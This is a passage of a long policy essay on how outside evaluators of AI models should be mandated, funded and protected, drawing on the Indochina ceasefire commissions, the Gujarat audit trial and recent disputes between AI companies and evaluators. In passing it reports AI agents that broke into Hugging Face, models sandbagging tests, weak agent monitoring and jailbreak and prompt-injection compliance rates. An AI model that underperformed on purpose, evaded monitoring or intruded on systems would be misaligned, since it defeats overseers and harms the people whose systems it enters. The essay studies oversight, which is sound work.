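The 1954 agreements that ended France's war in Indochina set up similar commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, with Canada from the Western side, Poland from the communist side and India in the chair. *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023) collects the memories of Canadians who served on them. The Vietnam commission did reasonably well for a year, while both the French and the communist Viet Minh wanted the French to leave. After that, its need for unanimity on major decisions crippled it. Canadian diplomats had trouble recalling a single Polish vote against North Vietnam, and they say they themselves censured the South. These accounts come from only one delegation, which was also passing information to the Americans.

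Its field inspection teams had two members from each country and could act only if all of them agreed. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, they could usually inspect a ship or site only after the embarrassing cargo had gone, and they never found anything.

The commission could publish over one member's objection, so India had the deciding vote when Canada and Poland disagreed. In 1962 India joined Canada in reporting, over Polish dissent, that North Vietnam was sending armed men and weapons south. In 1965 it joined Poland in a report on American bombing, to which Canada attached a minority statement. Between those reports, Canadians and Indians finished a legal report on the North's campaign in the South, but India refused to release it. A neutral member with the deciding vote has its own interests, and India was courting the Soviet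 Union at the time.

The commission that replaced it in 1973 had four members (Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland) and a stricter rule. The protocol in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973) required all four to agree on a report. If they didn't, the commission would forward their different views, but these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission".

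Both sides reported at least 18,000 ceasefire violations in the first six months, according to the Government of Canada's *Operation GALLANT*. The commission took up 1,081 complaints while Canada was a member, 95% of them from South Vietnam. The Canadian account is inconsistent about how many the commission properly investigated, but clear that it wrote few reports. The Poles or Hungarians often concluded that the South was to blame and that no further investigation was needed. The commission did better at supervising the release of more than 32,000 prisoners of war, which both sides wanted. Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025), in *Between Frustration and Success*, similarly call it a partial success because it helped Canada's American ally despite "blurred mandates".

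In the lake example, a unanimity rule can keep outsiders from learning anything. Suppose the northern village's nominee blocks every accusation against the north. The commission then publishes nothing whether the north cheats or not, so an outsider who thought there was a 20% chance of cheating has no reason to change that estimate. If the southern nominee could publish alone, her accusation would raise the estimate somewhat, even if the outsider feared she was biased, and a clean report from her would lower it sharply.

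Pairing nationalities can be useful if each member is allowed to speak alone. A Polish officer's separate opinion that northern troops had broken the truce, or a Canadian's that southern troops had, would have been more valuable than most unanimous reports.

A unanimous finding is hard to dismiss, and the parties may refuse to sign a mandate that requires less than unanimity. The UN's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) adds that building consensus takes time but gives the parties a sense of ownership. That might justify requiring unanimity to change the mandate, but it is a poor reason to let one member stop an inspection.

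### Consent, and taking it back

A monitor without enforcement power needs an invitation, so its mandate must settle how quickly a party can withdraw that invitation. Few parties will sign without a right to leave, but a party that can leave overnight could do so just before a bad report.

The Indochina commissions lost the parties' consent in several ways. France's military command signed the 1954 ceasefire and dissolved itself in 1956. South Vietnam had never signed and refused to take over France's obligations, so the Vietnam commission had one legal party instead of two. In March 1965 North Vietnam told the commission it was no longer welcome, saying it couldn't protect the commission from American attacks. North Korea later used changes of government as grounds to expel the Czechs from the Korean commission in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split up, and the Poles two years later.

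AI companies merge, reorganise and move models between subsidiaries, so a mandate should bind whoever controls the model. It should also set a notice period longer than the test.

Monitors also need a way to leave. Canada joined the 1973 commission for a sixty-day trial period, extended it, and left at the end of July. Its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, said an observation team's only hope was that the two parties had entered into their agreement genuinely (Reuters, *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal*, 1973). Before Canada left, the head of its delegation had publicly complained about obstruction, an approach Canadians called the "open mouth policy". A deadline and a right to speak let Canada credibly threaten to leave, which most monitors cannot do, though the fighting continued.

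### What the monitor inspects

The fixed teams of 1954 could not leave their assigned areas. Mobile teams were supposed to patrol the gaps, but the agreement did not set their number. Neither kind of team kept weapons out, because both Vietnamese governments kept inspectors away from the ports and airfields when the cargo arrived.

A mandate to test one named AI model has similar gaps. The company may use a stronger model internally, or may release a different version from the one the evaluators tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They want auditors to examine the company's models, computers, security and decision-making together.

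Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some stake in more auditing, but the point is sound. The argument for a narrow scope is that companies are more likely to accept it and evaluators are more likely to get it right. A narrow inspection isn't misleading if its conclusion covers only what was inspected.

### How deep, and when

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them, in four AI Assurance Levels.

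| Level | Time and access | What could escape it | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; auditors query several versions of a model, with some filters off | Any deliberate concealment, since auditors mostly take the company's word | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
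| 3, high | Years; all models, training data and staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; everything above, with checks on the hardware | New evasion techniques and unknown flaws in cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed large investments starting soon.

At level 4 the auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several teams, chosen independently and sharing no dependencies, would each have full access to the organisation. They would inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. The computers would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the chips would supply attestation, meaning cryptographic evidence that a stated program ran on a stated model. The auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and would pay bounties to employees who reported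 hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues had arms control in mind, and mention US–China cooperation on safety standards as a possible use. They concede that a very sceptical party, one that expects the company to exploit any chance to deceive, still wouldn't rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high. That is a fair description of a rival, so rivals who expect to be cheated need level 4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote.

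They also expect level 4 to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances. This would create a new problem between Washington and Beijing, because if one government clears an auditor to see its secrets, the other will see that auditor as its rival's agent.

Money is a smaller obstacle. They roughly estimate that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1.

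Developers were offering much less. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI companies, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes their practices. The developer decides when to engage assessors and in how much depth, based on what it thinks most useful. It provides "only the minimum information necessary" and protects its training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which Level 3 auditors would need to see. For assessors using their own methods, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. A version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful".

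The companies have reason for this caution, because any outsider with deep access could leak or steal the model, and a rival's nominee has more motive than most. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that sensitive material be split so that no one person sees all of it. That seems the most likely compromise, although export controls may bar foreign nationals from some of the information.

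The mandate should set a minimum number of working days, counted from when the evaluator's access works. Otherwise a late start can use up part of a short engagement, as when SecureBio lost one of its five days.

### Who sets the threshold

The 1973 agreement had a good threshold for weapons. Each South Vietnamese side could replace a destroyed or worn-out weapon only with one weapon that had the same characteristics. Inspectors could have applied this rule by counting if they had been able to reach the places where weapons arrived.

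AI developers usually set the thresholds for their own models. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that support the companies' own safety frameworks, which contain the thresholds. A developer knows its model best and has to act on the result, but a threshold written by one rival won't reassure the other, and two companies with different thresholds could both pass while presenting very different risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define the measures and success criteria, and to register them before testing so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the result.

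For two rivals, I would go further than either, partly because the evaluator may also favor one of them. Both companies should agree on a single threshold for both models before the first test. The evaluator should then publish the score as well as the pass or fail. A model that breaks into 39 practice computers when the limit is 40 deserves a different reaction from one that breaks into three. Publishing the score also helps if a model has sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed, because a result just under the limit would attract suspicion.

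### Facts only, or names as well

The UN separates verifying that an incident broke the agreement from investigating who was responsible, and an oversight body above the monitors usually assigns the blame. Words like "verification" have no set definitions, so the UN advises parties to agree on what each one permits.

A facts-only mandate is easier to sign and renew, as the long-lived mission in Ukraine showed. But a monitor deters violations mainly by naming violators, and the OPCW's members had to fight to give it that power after the attacks began.

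Whether a mandate for AI evaluators should cover attribution or only facts depends on the job. If evaluators test a model that a company has handed over, its owner is already known, so little is lost by limiting the mandate to facts. If an unknown agent breaks into a hospital network, people will want to know whose agent it was and whether anyone told it to attack. A mandate for investigating incidents therefore needs to include attribution from the start.

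### Drafts, redactions and publication

The companies have good reasons to see a draft, since evaluators make mistakes and a report on hacking ability may contain instructions for hacking. But a right to correct the draft could end up letting companies rewrite it, an issue evaluators and a developer have argued about this year.

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors would record each of its objections and how they dealt with it. The board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditors certify as fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions.

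A summary written by the company works for its own board, but a rival needs more. Between rivals, it would be safer if the monitor wrote the public version and the company could only request deletions, each of which the monitor would mark in the text.

A mandate should also require publication by default on a fixed date. Canada and India completed a legal report in 1963, but nobody could publish it without India's agreement. The mandate should also name a recipient who has to respond. Before joining the 1973 commission, Canada asked for a "continuing political authority" to receive the commission's reports, but failed to get one.

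### How to contest a finding

The 1973 agreement could leave disputes unresolved. The armies' joint commission had to act unanimously, and when it couldn't, it referred the disagreement to the international commission, which also had to act unanimously.

A mandate could send disputes to an arbitrator, to the monitor's head for a binding ruling (as in Aceh), or to a second team that repeats the work. The UN favours settling disputes at the lowest level that can do it and passing up only what remains, which keeps small quarrels from growing. For a disputed measurement, a repeat by different people is best, because it can change the mind of someone who distrusts the first team. The first evaluators must have recorded their procedures well enough for others to follow. Repeating the work may cause delay, so the original report should stay public, with the objection attached, while the second team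 works.

### How the mission ends

Under the 1973 agreement, part of the commission's work would end when it had done its tasks, and the rest would end at the request of the government that emerged from South Vietnam's general elections. Those elections never took place, and the commission ended when the South Vietnamese government fell on 30 April 1975. Its predecessor had lasted almost nineteen years, about eight of them after open war had made it useless. James Taylor, a Canadian who served in Hanoi in the 1950s, said that it is "almost impossible to kill an international organization".

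An AI mandate needs to set when a finding expires, as well as when the monitor's term ends, because a developer can change a model within days of a test. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's certificate state the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse or drop to a lower level when those change materially. A company may object that this punishes it for routine updates, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count.

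### A specimen mandate

Suppose an American company, Alder, and a Chinese one, Birch, each want to know whether the other's next model can break into computer networks without human help. Each agrees to submit one model to a monitor. The following mandate would fit on a page.

| Clause | Text | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff | Alder and Birch each nominate one tester, and together they choose a third. Any tester may run any agreed test and publish a separate opinion. | Teams in Vietnam that needed unanimity before they could inspect |
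| 2. Consent | This mandate binds any later owner of either model. A company may withdraw on 30 days' notice, which the monitor publishes. Testing continues meanwhile. | The French command's disappearance in 1956; an exit just before a bad result |
| 3. Scope | The monitor tests one named version from each company and compares it with the version on sale after release. Its report covers nothing else. | Conclusions about a whole company from one model |
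| 4. Access | Testers work in the developer's building, with the model's refusals switched off, and take away only their scores and notes. | A test of the refusals alone; theft of the model |
| 5. Time | Testers get 20 working days with each model, counted from when access works. | Late access that uses up the test period |
| 6. Threshold | Both models attempt the same 100 practice computers, which neither company has seen. Forty break-ins cross the line. The monitor publishes the score. | Each company setting its own line, or moving it afterwards |
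| 7. Findings | The monitor reports what each model did. It does not judge either company's motives. | A quarrel over blame that stops the testing |
| 8. Draft | Each company has five days to correct facts in the section on its own model and request deletions. An arbitrator rules on deletions, and the monitor marks each one. | A right to correct that becomes a right to rewrite |
| 9. Publication | The monitor publishes both results together, 30 days after the last test, without needing anyone's approval. | The report that India held back; one company seeing its rival's result and then leaving |
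| 10. Disputes | A company may ask a second team to repeat a test within 20 working days. The first report stays public. | Disputes that circle between deadlocked committees |
| 11. End | A finding lapses after six months or when the company retrains the model. The mandate ends with the last finding. The arbitrator keeps a sealed record for five years. | A mission that outlives its use; stale reassurance |

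Clause 4 would be the hardest to agree to because it puts Birch's nominee in Alder's building with a model without safeguards, and Alder's nominee in Birch's. If the companies or their governments refused, each company could let the jointly chosen tester work alone. But they would lose the most persuasive evidence available, which is a rival's nominee finding no problems despite having a strong motive to find them.

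Even with every clause intact, this is roughly a level 1 audit with a few features of level 2. It assumes the company submits the model it says it is submitting. If Alder passed, Birch would still have to wonder about the models Alder did not submit.

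## Who chooses, pays and edits today's AI evaluators?

In Alder and Birch's mandate, each side nominates a tester, but most real evaluators work for the party they inspect, or at least depend on its goodwill. The best evidence on how this affects their reports comes from inspections of factory chimneys in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

The state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose its own auditor, negotiate the fee and pay it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, a lottery assigned the auditor and a central pool paid a fixed fee. Independent engineers later repeated some of the auditors'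 measurements. In the second year, the auditors assigned by lottery also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and even if every reported violation was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered a neighbour's estimate of the chance that a plant was breaking the rule from 59% to 56%.

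The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful about plants assigned to them by lottery than about plants that had hired them. So dishonest auditors were not the reason Gujarat's old system failed, which weakens the argument that an AI evaluator can be trusted because its staff have integrity.

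The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The result may not carry straight over to AI. The trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if engineers hadn't repeated the measurements. Repeating a chimney reading is also easy, whereas repeating an AI evaluation takes a second team with the same access to the model, and two honest teams may get different results. Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, but Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for laws on independent verification, told NPR that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world.

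The largest difference is that Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse an audit and the regulator could close them down, so the plants that polluted most had the most to fear from an accurate report. A monitor without enforcement power might get similarly truthful reports, but it has less reason to expect an improvement like Gujarat's drop in pollution.

### Where the money comes from

The best-known AI evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Its donors include the UK government's AI Security Institute and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones,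 but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models.

METR can afford this policy. It reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with the AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who could otherwise work for them.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the companies it tests. METR has disclosed that its free use of models and its work on unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reported. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise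 will usually have met.

Other nonprofits include Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline, but OpenAI did not name them. It also promised that no payment would depend on the result. That rule is sensible, but it would not have fixed Gujarat's old system, where an auditor could lose next year's contract for reporting the truth.

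Commercial firms have more complicated interests. The large consulting company Accenture agreed to buy the British AI firm Faculty, along with its staff of about 400, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). In September, Faculty became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. But Accenture was already selling Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture professionals on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned this conflict of interest.

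In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent for this conflict. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but had separated from it before Enron collapsed. Nobody has shown that Faculty has softened a finding, but a competitor of Anthropic's would be foolish to trust a clean report from Faculty as much as one from an evaluator without this conflict.

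Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are funded by taxes, so they don't need the companies' money. But they do need the companies to give them access, and a foreign government will see them as agents of their home governments.

### The argument over who edits

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down and to bring outside evaluators inside their companies. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for these evaluators.

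Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

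OpenAI's published terms from November 2025 were stricter. They required assessors to get written approval for any publication, and they counted the assessor's own results on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. If the October reply describes the new contracts accurately, OpenAI has since relaxed its terms considerably.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for already public models earlier this year and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the proposed ban on working at two companies would have a drawback for rivals, because no individual could compare both companies' systems from the inside.

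On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. It described three tiers of evaluator, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, among others |
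| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly object | None announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. However, a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its inspectors to leave.

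A right to block publication does less damage if everyone knows that an evaluation took place. Suppose the schoolteacher at the lake needs the northern village's approval to publish, and the village blocks every accusation. If the south knows she was on the jetty, it can learn as much from her silence as from an accusation, and its belief that the north cheated should rise from 20% to 67%. Suppose instead that she works only half of the seasons, and nobody outside the northern village knows which. Her silence will usually mean that she wasn't there, so the south's belief should rise only to 29%. Anthropic has publicly named SecureBio as a reviewer, so people would notice if its review never appeared. A company that hires a first-tier evaluator without announcing it could hide a bad result.

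### What an evaluator leaves out by herself

Over the summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that in drafting it they took into account the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

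That admission is to their credit, but it worries me more than the redactions do, because readers can see where text was redacted but not where an author chose a milder word. Neither organisation needed OpenAI's money, but both wanted OpenAI and other companies to give them access in future.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. The three published a letter on 8 October urging the company to keep working with outside researchers.

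Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

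OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

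Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has given no details, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. There is only the researchers' word for what managers told them. The two versions do overlap, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

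Whichever version is true, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to say less to evaluators. An embedded evaluator can't read everything, so she depends on employees to tell her where to look. If the difference between helping her and leaking to her is unclear, cautious employees will withhold even information they are allowed to share. Anthropic has made a better start by telling its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Nobody knows yet how it will treat an employee who shares something embarrassing.

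Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. There was no public sign of this by 22 October, when METR published the weaknesses that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. However, most of that work was probably complete before the dismissals.

### METR's October review

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the section relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

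On 20 October, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's August report that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

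Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic, and others think it exaggerates the dangers of AI. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan attack, suggests both. It points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate of Amodei's, and has ties to effective altruism. Even readers who think METR protects Anthropic have reason to believe its criticism of the monitoring, and those who think it alarmist have reason to believe its view that the risk was low.

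### The November assessment

On 5 November, METR published an investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent about eleven weeks interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores.

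Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say which ones depended on missing evidence, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, so another reader might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

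This gap was much larger than in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument if the danger is that AI development is going too fast. It also means that competitors could most easily use the same evidence that would be most likely to convince them.

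OpenAI, or an official in Beijing, might doubt the finding because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. The finding is therefore not clearly an admission against Anthropic's interest, which would have made it more credible. A suspicious reader could imagine Anthropic welcoming the headline and redacting the evidence that qualified it. METR's freedom to state its own conclusions makes that less likely, and so does its record of criticising Anthropic. The finding is also easier to trust because some of METR's staff had expected a much smaller effect. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

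Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, because METR published the benchmark trend. They have much less evidence about what caused the speedup or whether it will continue, which is what a rival would most want to know before deciding whether to race. A government that expected the worst could reasonably assume that the redacted pages confirm its fears, so a redacted warning may make a rival more anxious without helping it decide what to do.

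The report did have some effect. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### Four remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest ones. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period. This would solve the problem with a firm like Faculty, whose parent has other business with the company it tests. It would do little for METR, which already refuses the companies' money. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would start the fund, which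 would make the fund's first choices easy to attack.

Assigning evaluators by lottery would address a different weakness, the company's power to reward a friendly evaluator by inviting her back. Companies would object, with some justification, to admitting strangers to their most secret work, but they could vet a list of evaluators for security in advance and let the lottery choose from it. However, Anthropic has only one evaluator in its top tier, so for now the lottery would have only one candidate.

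Disclosing redactions is the easiest remedy, and METR's agreement with Anthropic already lets METR publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This stops a company from passing off an edited report as a complete one, but the reader still has to trust the evaluator's description of the gap. Agreeing beforehand on narrow categories of secrets that a company may remove would help more. McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so the new limits on redaction haven't yet had a test as hard as that assessment. The causes of Anthropic's acceleration would be a good test, because they are commercially valuable but not obviously customer data, legal advice or model architecture.

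Legal protection would address the fear of losing access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Daniel Kokotajlo wants the law to go further and require outside evaluations, specifying how extensive they must be. If developers had to admit outside investigators after every serious incident, METR and Redwood would not have needed to worry that a harsh report would keep the next investigators out.

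A law like that would be closer to Gujarat's system than anything the companies have offered. It would also move control over access from the companies to a government. That should help Google believe a report on OpenAI, but Beijing would have a new reason to doubt it.

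## Have AI rivals accepted each other's evaluations?

Rivals can test each other's models without a neutral evaluator. The US government has tested several Chinese models, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's. Competitors are among the least independent evaluators, so by the arithmetic of the lake example, their criticism of a rival's model should persuade few sceptics, but their praise should be easy to believe.

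### American tests of Chinese models

The American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI can test the leading Chinese developers' models without an invitation because they are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure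 model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow hostile instructions meant to divert them from their work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He was right about hacking. In figures that CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's best model was 33 points behind GPT-5 on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but only about one point behind Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Lutnick also gave Beijing an easy excuse to ignore the careful parts of the work, because he was in charge of the evaluators and was using their results to advertise American products.

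The December figures came from CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three older DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model so far, but well behind the American models at hacking (40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5). Kimi had the highest score of all seven models on one set of competition mathematics problems. It repeated about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

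### The eight-month gap

The next DeepSeek model led to an open disagreement about test results. DeepSeek's own tests put its V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) reported in May that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reached that figure using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the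 time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The results on individual benchmarks explain most of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |
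| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 matches Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics problems, as DeepSeek claimed, but falls behind on the two benchmarks with hidden tasks. One reason may be that public tasks end up in developers' training data, so a model has already seen them. That can't fully explain the gap, because V4 also did badly on the public hacking benchmark, which DeepSeek had left out of its own report.

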